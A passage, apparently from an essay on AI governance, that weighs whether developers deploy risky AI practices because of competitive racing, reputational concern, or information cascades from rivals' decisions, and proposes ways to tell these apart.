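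Similar technology makes the race to deploy worse, because an early lead is worth most when both systems turn out to be safe, and similar systems tend to be safe or unsafe together. But if the two systems have the same risks and testing reveals little, each firm may instead wait for the other to deploy and see whether that system is safe. Choi and colleagues find that, as the chance of an unsafe system rises, the firms go from deploying too early to deploying too little. Eventually neither deploys, which at that point is also best for their combined profits.

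If competition lowers the bar for deployment from 90 to 50 per cent, a cascade can start after one deployment rather than two. But if a developer is under so much pressure that it would deploy whatever its evidence, rivals can learn nothing about safety from its decision. Rivals who understand this should give the decision little weight, so the danger is greatest when they underestimate how much competition influenced it.

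Companies' public statements fit a race better than a cascade. Anthropic defended its February policy on competitive grounds, and in August it called for a way to verify and coordinate a slower pace across the industry "as soon as possible". A company that thought the current pace was safe because its rivals had chosen it would have no reason to ask for this. But blaming competition sounds better than admitting that it relied on a rival's judgment, so these statements don't rule out a cascade.

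Better evidence would come from how a developer responds when only one thing about its rival is different.

| Observation | Cascade | Race | Reputation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's private estimate of the risk after the rival deploys | Falls | Stays the same | Stays the same |
| It learns that the rival ran no tests | Stops copying | Keeps copying | Keeps copying |
| The rival serves different customers | Keeps copying | Has little reason to copy | Keeps copying |

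Private estimates of risk would be the most revealing evidence. A developer could ask its safety staff to write down how risky they think a practice is, both before and after a rival's decision becomes public. If their estimates fell when all they had learned was that the rival had gone ahead, they would be treating its decision as evidence that the practice is safe. If the estimates stayed the same and the company deployed anyway, a race or concern for reputation would be a more likely explanation. Outside evaluators with permanent access to the company could collect the estimates at the time, before anyone had a reason to remember them differently.
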